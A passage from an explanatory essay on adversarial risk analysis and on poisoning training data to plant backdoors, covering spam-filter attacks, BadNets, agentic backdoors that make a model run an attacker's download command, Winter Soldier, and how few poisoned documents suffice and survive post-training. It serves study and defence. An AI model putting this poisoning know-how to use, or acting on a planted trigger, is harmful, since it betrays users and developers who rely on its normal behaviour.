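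*A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (2011) says an analyst can represent terrorists' decisions either as uncertainties for the defender or as decisions by the attacker. Rios and Rios Insua combine the two approaches in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*. Their defender describes the attackers she thinks possible, with their various aims and beliefs, and works out the best choice for each. She then uses the proportion that would choose a particular attack as her probability for it.

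This method can lead to an infinite regress, because an attacker's best choice may depend on what he expects the defender to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua continue until the defender has no more information to add, and then use a probability distribution that expresses ignorance. They require a check on whether the answer is sensitive to that distribution, because if it is, the defender's conclusion rests on a guess.

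### Deterrence, secrecy and deception

The attacker in the two-site example strikes with probability 0.4 whatever the owner does. A real attacker might give up if the most he could achieve was not worth the trouble. If he needed to cause a loss of at least 60, levelling the sites at 55.6 would stop the attack, while putting everything into B would leave A as tempting as before. An assessor who treats the attacker like a storm, which can't be deterred, will miss this benefit.

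Defence can also make an attacker try harder. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, modelled an attacker who decides how much effort to spend after seeing the defences. In one of their examples, the probability of damage is

*P* = *a* / (10(*a* + *d* + *c*))

where *a* is the attacker's effort, *d* is the defender's investment and *c* is the security the target had to begin with. The attacker compares the value he puts on the damage with the cost of his effort.

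If the attacker values the damage at 500, each unit of effort costs him 1, and *c* is 1, his best effort against an undefended target is about 6.1, and the probability of damage is 8.6 per cent. If the defender invests 11.5, he roughly doubles his effort to 12.5, and the probability falls to 5 per cent, rather than the 3.3 per cent it would have reached if his effort had stayed the same. Further investment makes him reduce his effort, and at 49 he gives up. A defender who ignored his reaction would overestimate the value of her early spending, and might stop before reaching the level at which he begins to reduce his effort.

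Zhuang and Bier conclude that a defender should generally advertise her defences. If she chooses first and in public, she can always make the same investment she would have made in secret, so she does at least as well, provided the attacker has a single best response to it. She may also do better, because only defences the attacker knows about can deter him. In their model, secret investment never completely deters an attacker who would otherwise be interested in the target. If it did, the defender would have no reason to spend the money, and the attacker would know that.

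Zhuang and Bier's argument assumes that each side knows the other's aims, costs and options. Rios and Rios Insua think this is unrealistic for terrorism, because both sides try to conceal this information. Zhuang and Bier also say that their model's parameters are hard to estimate and that they do not intend it to support particular decisions. Their argument is also about advertising how much a defender invests, which is different from publishing the details. For example, an airline can announce that undercover marshals travel on some of its flights without saying which. Hijackers then have to assume that any flight might be guarded, whereas a published list would direct them to the unguarded flights.

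Secrecy is less useful when the owner has already balanced the defences. In the two-site example, the attacker gains nothing by learning the owner's plan, because both sites offer him the same result. Secrecy is more useful when the owner has had to leave a site weak and the attacker does not know which one, but it lasts only until someone reveals the weak site or the attacker tries both.

A defender uses deception to give the attacker a false belief. A company might set up a decoy server full of worthless files, so that an intruder wastes his time and reveals himself. A flood cannot be misled. Deception has a drawback that secrecy does not, because a decoy good enough to fool an intruder may also fool the company's own staff.

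Brown and Cox suggest that giving attackers better information can reduce the danger. In their example with attacks A and B, an attacker who can investigate both will not attack if he finds that neither would work. The probability of an attack falls from 1 to 0.72, and they describe this as the case with the lowest risk to the defender. But by their own figures, every attack he does make will succeed, so the probability of a successful attack is 0.72, compared with 0.6 if he could investigate neither and had to choose B without knowing whether it would work. Informing the attacker helps the defender only if the information stops attacks that would have succeeded, for instance by convincing him that he would be caught afterwards.

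### Measures that work whatever the cause

Other measures reduce the harm from both accidents and attacks. A company that keeps a copy of its records can restore them after a fire or a theft. Under what Hendrycks calls the principle of least privilege, each clerk can open only the files he needs, which limits the damage a careless or corrupt clerk can do. Hendrycks also describes a laboratory with two chemicals that would explode if somebody mixed enough of them. The laboratory puts a different person in charge of each and locks the cupboards, so no one person can collect a dangerous quantity of both, whether by mistake or on purpose.

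How much these measures protect still depends on the cause. If two copies of a file each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a year, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. That figure does not apply to an intruder who can reach both copies, because he will delete both. The company needs to keep one copy where a person who has broken into its network cannot alter it. Zhuang and Bier also show that an attacker who prefers a small chance of a large gain may find it worthwhile to attack two targets together when neither would be worth attacking alone. They suggest that this may help explain why the terrorists of September 2001 attacked four targets at once.

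Recovery depends least on the cause. A hospital with a generator and staff who have practised working without computers can treat patients after a storm, a software fault or an attack. These preparations can also deter anyone who wants to stop the hospital working. Brown and Cox recommend that governments spend less effort on guessing where terrorists will strike and more on finding the investments that would best keep essential services running. They argue that the important question for an electricity grid is whether losing a substation would cause a widespread blackout like the accidental one in the north-eastern United States in 2003.

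These measures are the strongest part of the case for all-hazards planning, in which a government or company looks for protection that works against every kind of emergency. Zhuang and Bier add that strengthening one target against attack may only send the attacker to another, so defending individual targets becomes less cost-effective as the number of possible targets grows. Flood barriers do not have this disadvantage, because floods do not choose where to strike based on which towns are protected.

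In one of Zhuang and Bier's examples, adding a second target changes the best plan for the first. When the first target stands alone, the defender does best to protect it against attack and spend nothing on natural disasters. When there is also a target that the attacker values 30 times as much, he turns his attention to that one, and the defender does best to protect the first target against natural disasters and the second against attack. Zhuang and Bier suggest that the Department of Homeland Security may have been wrong to put so much more emphasis on terrorism than on natural disasters.

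Their conclusion applies to strengthening large numbers of separate targets, not to intelligence or border security, which may stop an attacker wherever he means to strike. Their model supports all-hazards planning only indirectly, because the defender spends separately on each danger and has no measure that protects against both. They note that all-hazards planners tend to concentrate on emergency response rather than prevention, and do not explicitly consider how terrorists will react. A sensible planner would first fund the measures that work against everything, then ask how an adversary would respond to them.

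### When nobody can put a probability on intent

An assessor often cannot say whether the chance of an attack in the coming year is 2 per cent or 20, but she may not need to know this to decide where to put protection. If the owner of the two sites is worried only about the attacker, levelling is the best plan whether the probability of an attack is 0.4 or 0.04, because changing that probability scales the expected loss of every plan by the same factor. The probability does affect how much protection is worth buying.

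Where the probability does matter, she can calculate the value at which her decision would change. Rios and Rios Insua give invented figures for a government deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. Marshals would reduce an attempted hijacking's chance of success from 80 per cent to 10 per cent. On a scale where 100 is the best outcome, the government values a year without a successful hijacking at 100 if it has no marshals and at 80 if it has paid for them. A year with a successful hijacking scores 10 without marshals and 0 with them.

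If the chance of an attempt is *p*, the expected score is 80 − 8*p* with marshals and 100 − 72*p* without. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.31. Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 5 or 15 per cent do not need to settle the question, since the expected score is higher without marshals in either case. Brown and Cox point out that information has no value to a decision-maker if it cannot change the decision, so a report that could only move the estimate within that range would be worth nothing for this decision.

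If the plausible range includes the value at which the decision changes, the assessor can compare how each plan performs in several scenarios. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the plan whose worst expected loss is smallest, which is a form of robust optimisation. In their example with attacks A and B, the defender does not know which attacks her opponent can investigate in advance. The expected deaths, in thousands, follow from their figures:

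| What the attacker can investigate | Defend heavily against A | Defend heavily against B | Defend lightly against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither attack | 600 | 60 | 120 |
| B only | 612 | 180 | 144 |
| Both attacks | 450 | 342 | 144 |
| Worst case | 612 | 342 | 144 |

Defending lightly against both is the robust choice. Compared with defending heavily against B, it leads to 60,000 more deaths if the attacker can investigate neither attack, but 198,000 fewer if he can investigate both. The defender can make this choice without estimating how likely either case is. But if she has good reason to think that he can investigate neither, she should take that into account, and defending heavily against B may be better.

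How well the method works depends on which scenarios the defender lists. If she includes a far-fetched disaster, she may spend everything on it, because a worst-case rule ignores how likely each scenario is. The plan may also fail if the attacker does something she left out. She should record why she included each scenario and check whether the chosen plan would change if she removed it.

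## How contaminated training data plants a backdoor

The attacker in the two-site example saw the defences before he chose where to strike. Someone who poisons training data usually has to act first, planting samples that the developer later collects along with other data and trains on. He therefore has to predict how his samples will affect the model, and how hard that is depends on what he wants the finished model to do.

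### Three aims

An adversary may want to make a model worse in general, to make it fail on inputs he has chosen in advance, or to plant a backdoor. Early work on spam filters covers the first two aims. In their 2008 paper *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that learns from messages marked as good or as spam. They assumed an organisation that retrains the filter about once a week on everyone's incoming mail, so anybody who can send it an email can add to the training data. They limited the adversary to writing the body of a message, not its header, and assumed the filter would always learn his messages as spam.

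To make the filter worse in general, the experimenters added messages that contained an entire English dictionary. The filter learned these as spam, so ordinary words, and good mail containing them, came to look more like spam. With 101 of these messages in a training set of about 10,000, the filter misjudged so much good mail that most users would have been better off without it. A user who switches it off then sees the spam as well. The planted messages were only about 1 per cent of the training set, but they were very long. At 2 per cent, they held six or seven times as many words as all the genuine mail.

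Nelson and colleagues illustrate failure on chosen inputs with a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid. He sends the customer spam containing words he expects to find in the bid, such as the rival's name and products, and a filter trained on this spam later blocks the bid. The customer's other mail can arrive as usual, so the customer has less reason to notice. In the experiments, an adversary who guessed 30 per cent of the words in an email changed the filter's verdict on 60 per cent of his targets.

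A backdoor is more flexible because the adversary can add the trigger to inputs that did not exist when he poisoned the data. The contractor had to predict what the bid would say. With a backdoor in the filter, he could have put the trigger into any message he liked, even years later. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists single tokens, whole sentences and writing styles among the possible triggers for text.

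Any reasonable test will reveal that a model has become worse in general. But a test can miss a failure on inputs the attacker chose, just as it can miss a backdoor, because it may not include those inputs. An attacker who wants to discredit a product may be glad if everyone notices the damage, but one who wants to exploit the model needs the developer to keep using it.

### The two-level problem

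The adversary's task has a compact formal statement. Let *D* be the developer's *n* clean samples and *P* the adversary's *k* poisoned ones. The loss ℓ(*θ*, *s*) is a number that measures how far a model with parameters *θ* is from the answer recorded in sample *s*. The developer looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

*θ*(*P*) = argmin over *θ* of [ Σ ℓ(*θ*, *s*) for *s* in *D* + Σ ℓ(*θ*, *s*) for *s* in *P* ] / (*n* + *k*)

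"Argmin" means the value of *θ* that makes the expression as small as possible. The formula has separate sums for clean and poisoned samples, but the developer cannot tell which samples are poisoned, so she minimises the total. In practice, training finds good parameters rather than the best possible ones.

The adversary solves a different problem:

choose *P*, with *k* ≤ *K*, to maximise *G*(*θ*(*P*))

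*K* is the largest number of samples the adversary can plant, and *G* measures how well the resulting model serves him. If he wants to make the model worse in general, *G* is its average loss on ordinary inputs. If he wants it to fail on chosen inputs, *G* is the share of those inputs for which it gives the answer he wants. For a backdoor, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) sets two conditions. Accuracy on clean inputs must stay high enough for the user to accept the model, and inputs with the trigger must produce the wrong answers the adversary wants.

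The problem has two levels because the adversary's result depends on the developer's minimisation. To evaluate a particular *P*, he has to work out which model it would produce, which for a large model means training it. The problem is much easier for SpamBayes because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, adding one word to a planted message does not change the filter's score for any other word. If the filter will be trained on the message as spam, the adversary does best to include every word he wants it to associate with spam.

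For more complicated learning methods, researchers often assume the adversary knows things he rarely would. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which studies a method of sorting inputs into classes, assumes that he knows the learning algorithm and the developer's training data. It calls the assumption about the data generally unrealistic but defends the result as a worst-case analysis. A real adversary could use similar data instead.

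The attacker may not need to find the best *P*. Any *P* that gives him a good enough model will do, and for a backdoor he can try simply pairing the trigger with the behaviour he wants. Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors this way, so the difficulty of finding the best *P* gives the developer little protection.

### Why a backdoor does not disturb normal behaviour

A small number of poisoned samples can plant a backdoor even when clean samples far outnumber them. Suppose a developer has 10,000 clean, correctly labelled pictures of stop signs, and an adversary adds 100 pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticker, labelled as speed limit signs. The poisoned pictures make up only about 1 per cent of the total.

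Early in training, the model learns to recognise stop signs by their shape and colour. It therefore classifies the 100 stickered signs as stop signs, which does not match their labels, so their loss is high. The training program can adjust the parameters to reduce this loss in two main ways.

Training can shift the parameters so that the model sees every stop sign as more like a speed limit sign. This reduces the loss on the 100 poisoned pictures but raises it on the 10,000 clean ones, so training on the clean pictures reverses the shift. Training can also shift the parameters so that the model responds to the sticker. This reduces the loss on the poisoned pictures too, but barely affects the loss on the clean ones, because none of them has a sticker. Training on the clean pictures therefore doesn't reverse these shifts, and they accumulate until the model also fits the poisoned pictures.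 The model with the lowest average loss reads ordinary stop signs correctly and stickered ones as the adversary wants.

Many settings of the model's parameters fit the clean pictures about equally well but give different answers when a sign has a sticker on it. A model trained only on clean data would probably ignore the sticker, because it generalises from unmarked signs, but no sample in its training data requires it to. The poisoned samples train the model to give a particular answer when the sticker is present.

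This explanation depends on the trigger being rare in the clean data. If thousands of the developer's pictures had shown correctly labelled stop signs with yellow stickers, they would have counteracted the second kind of shift as well. Her test pictures usually come from the same source as her clean training data, so they lack the trigger too. Experimenters measuring a backdoor therefore have to add the trigger themselves. *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* (2023), for example, uses separate test sets in which every message carries the trigger.

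### A toy spam filter

A simple spam filter makes it possible to do the sums exactly. The filter and all its numbers are an illustration. It uses naive Bayes, a method that counts how many good and how many spam messages contain each word, and treats the words in a new message as independent pieces of evidence. For each word, it estimates

P(word | good) = (good messages with the word + 1) / (good messages + 2)

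and makes the same calculation for spam. The extra 1, known as add-one smoothing, prevents a word the filter has never seen from getting a probability of zero. The 2 is there because a word can be either present or absent. For each word in a message, the filter multiplies the odds that the message is good by P(word | good) / P(word | spam).

The clean data hold 500,000 good and 500,000 spam messages, and none of them contains a certain odd word. Both probabilities for that word are therefore 1 in 500,002, their ratio is 1, and the word has no effect on the filter's verdict. An adversary now plants 50 messages that contain the word and are marked good. The probabilities become

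P(word | good) = 51 / 500,052

P(word | spam) = 1 / 500,002

and the word favours "good" by about 51 to 1.

Suppose the rest of a message makes the odds 20 to 1 that it is spam, a probability of about 95 per cent. If the sender adds the unusual word, the odds become 20 to 51, so the probability falls to 20 / (20 + 51), or about 28 per cent. A filter that blocks anything above 50 per cent lets the message through. Messages without the unusual word get almost the same verdict as before, because 50 extra training messages hardly change the counts for words that appear in thousands.

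With ten times as much clean data, the planted messages' share of the total falls from 0.005 per cent to 0.0005 per cent. But the ratio is still about 51 to 1, because the numbers of good and spam messages both grow tenfold and the increases cancel out. In this example, the ratio depends on the number of planted messages rather than their share of the data.

This holds only because the clean data never contain the word. The result is different if one clean message in 100,000 happens to use it, whether good or spam:

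| Clean messages | Clean messages with the word | Planted messages | Word favours "good" by | Probability that the example message is spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | none | 50 | 51 to 1 | 28% |
| 10 million | none | 50 | 51 to 1 | 28% |
| 1 million | 10 | 50 | 9.3 to 1 | 68% |
| 10 million | 100 | 50 | 2 to 1 | 91% |

If the word appears even rarely in the clean data, the filter blocks the message, and adding more clean data makes the adversary's task harder. A developer who hopes that a large volume of clean data will dilute the poison is therefore assuming that those data include the trigger.

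The real SpamBayes uses a different formula, but it has the same property. According to Nelson and colleagues, it blends each word's record with a starting guess *x*, to which it gives a weight *s*. If a word appears in *N* messages and all of them are good, its spam score is

*s* × *x* / (*s* + *N*)

This expression does not include the size of the training set. Nelson and colleagues did not test such an attack, because the filter in their experiments learned all the planted mail as spam. They say that planted mail marked as good could enable more powerful attacks that put spam in a user's inbox.

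The adversary's options therefore depend on who labels the data. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2018) describes filters that automatically learn everything from known spam sources as spam. A spammer can add as many samples as he likes to such a filter's training data, but they will all be labeled spam, which does not help him plant the backdoor in the toy example.

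### Why a neural network need not follow this arithmetic

A naive Bayes filter keeps a separate count for every word and weighs the trigger against all the other evidence. If the odds were 1,000 to 1 in favor of spam, adding the trigger would lower them to about 20 to 1, and the filter would still block the message. In a neural network, every training sample shifts parameters that the network also uses for other inputs, so the effect of a poisoned sample depends on the model's size, the other training data and how the adversary wrote the sample. The network can also learn to let the trigger override everything else in the input.

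Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, show how much a model's size can affect its vulnerability to poisoning. They trained language models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of text, of which 0.1 per cent was poison. The poison linked a trigger to a command that would download and run a program chosen by the adversary. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1 per cent of the test prompts. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, did so on 92.7 per cent, although it had trained on the same quantity of poison.

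The form of the planted documents mattered even more. Some stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, and these produced the figures above. Others demonstrated it in a conversation between a user and an assistant, and with these the largest model's figure was only 3.2 per cent. The naive Bayes formula has no term for either difference. Researchers experimenting on language models have found cases in which the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data, which they could not have derived from the spam filter.

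A more flexible model can also keep poisoned data separate from the rest. Miller and colleagues explain that planted messages do so much damage to a naive Bayes filter because it has only one statistical description of spam, which those messages distort. When they gave the filter a mixture of several descriptions, the second absorbed nearly all of the attack and the original hardly changed.

They propose this as a defence, and it suits a developer whose adversary wants to make the filter worse in general. But it is less clearly helpful against backdoors. If a model can set planted samples apart without disturbing the rest of what it has learned, it can also hold a backdoor without losing accuracy. The developer benefits only if she then finds and removes the separate part.

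### The marked stop sign

The stickered stop signs in the example above come from a real experiment. In 2017, many people who could not afford to train a neural network paid a cloud company to train one for them. Gu and colleagues asked what a dishonest trainer could do to such a customer. The customer chooses the network's design, sends the training data, and accepts the finished parameters if the network does well enough on pictures she has withheld from the trainer.

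The trainer has to keep the customer's network design, because the customer would notice a change. This rules out adding a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the one that classifies the picture. The experiment tested whether a single network of the customer's design could learn both tasks from poisoned data.

Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits. They added copies of some training images with one bright pixel in the corner and the wrong label, and tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The networks gave the planted answer on at least 99.91 per cent of marked images. On clean images, their error rate was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without the altered copies.

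They then used 8,612 pictures of American roads, in which a network had to find stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note:

| Network | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
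| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

BadNets concludes that the backdoored networks' average accuracy is close enough to the honest network's to pass the customer's test. But the average hides a drop of 12 percentage points on speed-limit signs in the network with the bomb trigger. A customer who checked each type of sign separately might have sent that network back, though she would have had no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

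The experimenters also stuck a yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. In one of the later layers of a backdoored network, they found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present, while the other neurons behaved as usual. This is evidence for the earlier account, in which training adds a response to the trigger and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

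In a self-driving car, the classifier's output goes to the software that controls the brakes. If the output is "speed limit", the software won't stop the car for the sign, and the car may drive into the junction. Gu and colleagues tested only the classifier. A car that also used a map or detected crossing traffic might still stop, so the harm depends on how much the rest of the system relies on the classifier.

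Their adversary, who ran the training and could change anything about it, was also much more powerful than someone who edits a web page. In some of the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the training settings before the network would learn the poisoned data, which an outsider could not do. They also thought it notable that the digit attack worked when only 10 per cent of the training images were marked. An outsider could not realistically supply a tenth of the text that goes into a large language model. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn a backdoor from data and still work normally, but not that an outsider could plant one.

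The adversary in Hu and colleagues' experiments is closer to an outsider. He can only add documents to the pretraining data, and he knows nothing about the model's design or its later training. However, the experimenters put the documents into the training data themselves, so they did not test whether an outsider could get them there.

Normal behaviour was again almost unaffected. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5 per cent on standard tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean model. The poisoned models never produced the harmful command in response to ordinary requests, and they produced it at most 0.06 per cent of the time when the trigger was left out of the attack prompts. The harm is also more direct than with the stop sign, because an agent's output can be a command that the computer carries out, without a second system having to act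 on a wrong label.

### Backdoors that do not appear openly in the data

In the spam filter and the road-sign experiment, every poisoned sample contains both the trigger and the answer the adversary wants. A defender who somehow learned the trigger could search the training data for it and delete the samples that contain it. More recent experiments show that this defense would not always work.

Hu and colleagues used a family of ordinary-looking file paths, the text that tells a computer where a file is stored, as one of their triggers. They tested the largest model after the first stage of post-training, using some paths that had appeared in the poisoned data and some that had not. The model produced the harmful command on 92.2 per cent of prompts with paths from the poisoned data and 92.0 per cent of prompts with new ones. It had learned the pattern the paths shared, so blocking only the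 exact paths found in the poisoned data would leave the backdoor working.

She would have a similar problem if she searched for conversations in which an assistant misbehaves, because the more effective documents contained none. They read like technical notes, and the model acted on what they stated. But the harmful command appeared in the documents as fixed text, so a defender who knew the command could still have searched for it.

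*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can learn to answer a secret prompt with a secret response even when neither appears in its training data. The purpose was defensive. The owner of a collection of text can hide poison in it before publishing it, then try the secret prompt on a company's model to check whether the company trained on the collection without permission.

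A model can learn a secret that never appears in its training data. A neural network uses the same parameters for everything, so two texts that look quite different can shift them in nearly the same direction. Bouaziz and colleagues used a model of their own to search for texts that would affect the parameters much as training on the secret would. They put those texts in the data and left the secret out. This method cannot work on a naive Bayes filter, because its count for a word goes up only when the word appears.

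The secret sequence is absent from the data only as a whole. The sample of poison that Bouaziz and colleagues print contains several words from the sequence, scattered among others. To check whether such overlaps could explain the result, they planted pairs of words from the prompt and the response in otherwise random text, and the model learned the secret far less well.

Bouaziz and colleagues made the secret response from random tokens so that they could calculate the chance of a coincidence. They tested whether each token of the response was among the model's 20 most likely predictions, out of a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens. For a model that had never trained on the poison, the probability for each token is 20 / 49,136, or about 1 in 2,500. If the owner tries four secrets with one-token responses and all four succeed, the probability of a coincidence is about 3 in 100 trillion. They report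 results of this order for a model with 360 million parameters when 0.003 per cent of its training tokens were poison. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and longer responses, they report a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁵. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests.

These tiny probabilities are very strong evidence that a model trained on the poisoned data. They do not measure how reliably it produces the secret response, because a token can be among the 20 most likely without being the one the model outputs. An adversary would care more about reliability and would also want the model to do something useful to him, but Bouaziz and colleagues planted only meaningless strings. They did not test whether the secret survives post-training, and they assumed that whoever makes the poison knows how the target model divides text into tokens.

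The poison was also easy to spot because it read as gibberish. A standard filter for low-quality text rejected every sample, though a search for the complete secret would have found nothing. Bouaziz and colleagues warn that further work could make such samples harder to detect.

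## How much contaminated data is needed, and what survives later training

In the toy spam filter, adding clean data did not weaken a trigger that the clean data never contained. Whether language models behave the same way matters to developers because their training sets keep growing. This growth makes an attack harder if the adversary must contaminate a fixed share of the data, but not if he needs only a fixed number of documents. In that case, collecting more data may help him by drawing on more sites that he can edit.

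Researchers used to describe the amount of poison mostly as a share of the training data, and a typical figure for pretraining was 0.1 per cent. For a large model trained on 11 trillion tokens, the figure Vassilev and colleagues mention, that is 11 billion tokens, or roughly the text of 80,000 long novels. If an attack required that much text, poisoning a large model would be impractical for most adversaries.

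### Seventy-two models and 250 documents

In October 2025, Alexandra Souly and twelve colleagues tested this view by training language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier researchers had found to make the best use of a fixed amount of computing, so the larger models trained on far more clean text. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They trained each of the 24 resulting combinations three times to allow for chance, for a total of 72 models.

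The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. This behaviour is crude, but the experimenters could measure it during pretraining or as soon as pretraining ended. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests cannot be measured that early, because a model without safety training continues harmful text anyway. The backdoor has a visible effect only after post-training has taught the model to refuse.

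They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which expresses how hard a text is for a language model to predict. If a text has *N* tokens, and the model gave the *i*th token a probability of *pᵢ* after reading the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ* )

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in a text. Suppose a text has three tokens, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity is low for fluent prose, because each word makes some next words much more likely than others, and very high for random tokens.

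Davies and Gal gave each model 300 excerpts of ordinary text, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. They count an attack as successful if the trigger raises perplexity by more than 50, because the text is then noticeably worse. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed at every size.

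The 250 documents contained 1,680 tokens each on average, or 420,000 in all. Dividing by the size of each training set gives the share:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

In Anthropic's published chart of these runs, the smallest model had the weakest backdoor, even though the poisoned share of its training data was about 22 times the largest model's. If that share determined success, the largest model should have had the weakest backdoor. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 to 500 in the 13-billion-parameter model. With 500 documents, the final increase was between about 355 and 460 for all four model sizes, so "near-constant" describes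 those runs better than the 250-document runs.

A developer should not treat 250 poisoned documents as the minimum, because the experimenters did not test any number between 100 and 250. In the two largest models, perplexity began to rise after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

### Whether clean data dilutes the poison

In the main comparison, model size and clean data increased together. Larger models can learn more from each document, which could have hidden any dilution by the extra clean text. The runs with half and twice the usual text help separate the two effects because they vary the clean data fourfold at a fixed model size. In these runs too, perplexity climbed after roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

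Davies and Gal tested a much wider range of dataset sizes in fine-tuning, which costs far less than pretraining. They trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the backdoor needed. They also used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German instead of English when the prompt contained a trigger. In training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate passed 80 per cent at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

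They fitted a curve to the German results. If *n* is the number of examples in the training set and *k* the number of poisoned ones, then

success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*k*)

For a success rate of 80 per cent, this rearranges to

*k* = ln( ln(*n*/2) / 0.223 ) / 0.105

Because *n* is inside two logarithms, it has very little effect on *k*. Increasing the training set from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises *k* by about a sixth, from about 32 to about 37. Both values are lower than the 50 to 90 found in the experiments, perhaps because of rounding in the printed formula, but the ratio between the two calculated values does not depend on the rounded 0.9. Davies and Gal warn that many other formulas would fit the same results, so the curve summarizes their data but is a poor guide to training sets far outside the range they tested.

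The number of poisoned samples an adversary needs depends on the developer's training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment shifts the parameters. For the German backdoor, passing 80 per cent took 20 examples at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest.

The number of poisoned samples needed also depends on how they are spread through the data. A training program processes samples in batches and adjusts the parameters once per batch. Davies and Gal resumed the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers had published its intermediate versions, and gave it another language-switching backdoor. When they packed more poison into each batch, the model had to see more poisoned samples before the backdoor worked. In one test it needed about four batches made entirely of poison, or about 4,096 samples at 1,024 per batch. They suspect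 that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour, however many samples contribute to each. The figure of 250 therefore applies to a particular behaviour and training method, with the poison spread thinly.

### What post-training removes

People rarely use a model straight from pretraining, so a backdoor planted there matters mainly if it survives post-training. In 2024, *Sleeper Agents* showed that safety training could fail to remove a backdoor that researchers had put into a model by fine-tuning. This left open whether a backdoor from pretraining, which is followed by far more training, would be easier to remove.

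In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether poisoning survives later training in models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent, or 100 million, were poisoned. The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning, followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers without a separate reward model. They called an attack persistent if the finished model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one. This is a low bar, because a measurable effect may be of little use to an adversary.

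The researchers planted four behaviours in separate models. One was producing gibberish after a trigger, and it easily met the threshold. Some of the finished models produced gibberish on every prompt with the trigger and answered other prompts normally. Another trigger made a model repeat the text it had been given, which could expose a company's private instructions. In all but the smallest model, this trigger extracted more of that text than a handwritten attack on a clean model did.

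A bias in comparisons, which had no trigger, also persisted. It made a model favour one product over another or prefer a false statement, such as that California is larger than Texas. The experimenters compared the probabilities the model assigned to two prepared answers, so they measured a shift in those probabilities, not how often users would receive the false answer.

The fourth behaviour, compliance with harmful requests, did not measurably persist. With the trigger present, the poisoned models were no more likely than clean ones to give a harmful answer, though they often produced incoherent text.

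This failure has two plausible explanations, which lead to different forecasts. The safety training contained many harmful requests with safe answers, so it worked directly against the planted behaviour, whereas nothing in post-training concerned gibberish or repeated prompts. If that is why the backdoor failed, developers can expect safety training to remove backdoors that resemble what it already covers. But Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had only limited pretraining, may not have been capable enough to write a coherent harmful answer. If so, a more capable model might keep the backdoor.

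A smaller test by Davies and Gal fits the first explanation. They took models that switched to German after a trigger and trained them on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. In Pythia, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 of these examples brought it below 30 per cent, though not to zero. The training also targeted the exact behaviour they had planted, which a developer could not do as precisely without knowing what an adversary had planted. Davies and Gal say they did not assess whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, but Hu and colleagues cite the work as evidence that poisoned behaviour survives such training.

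Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor even when it isn't aimed at the backdoor. When Davies and Gal continued Pythia's pretraining with no more poison, the backdoor's success rate slowly fell. Three backdoors that all worked almost perfectly at first decayed at different speeds depending on how the experimenters had mixed in the poison, but three cases are too few to say why. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. An adversary's documents may therefore lose some of their effect if they arrive early in training, but the developer cannot tell how much without knowing what to look for.

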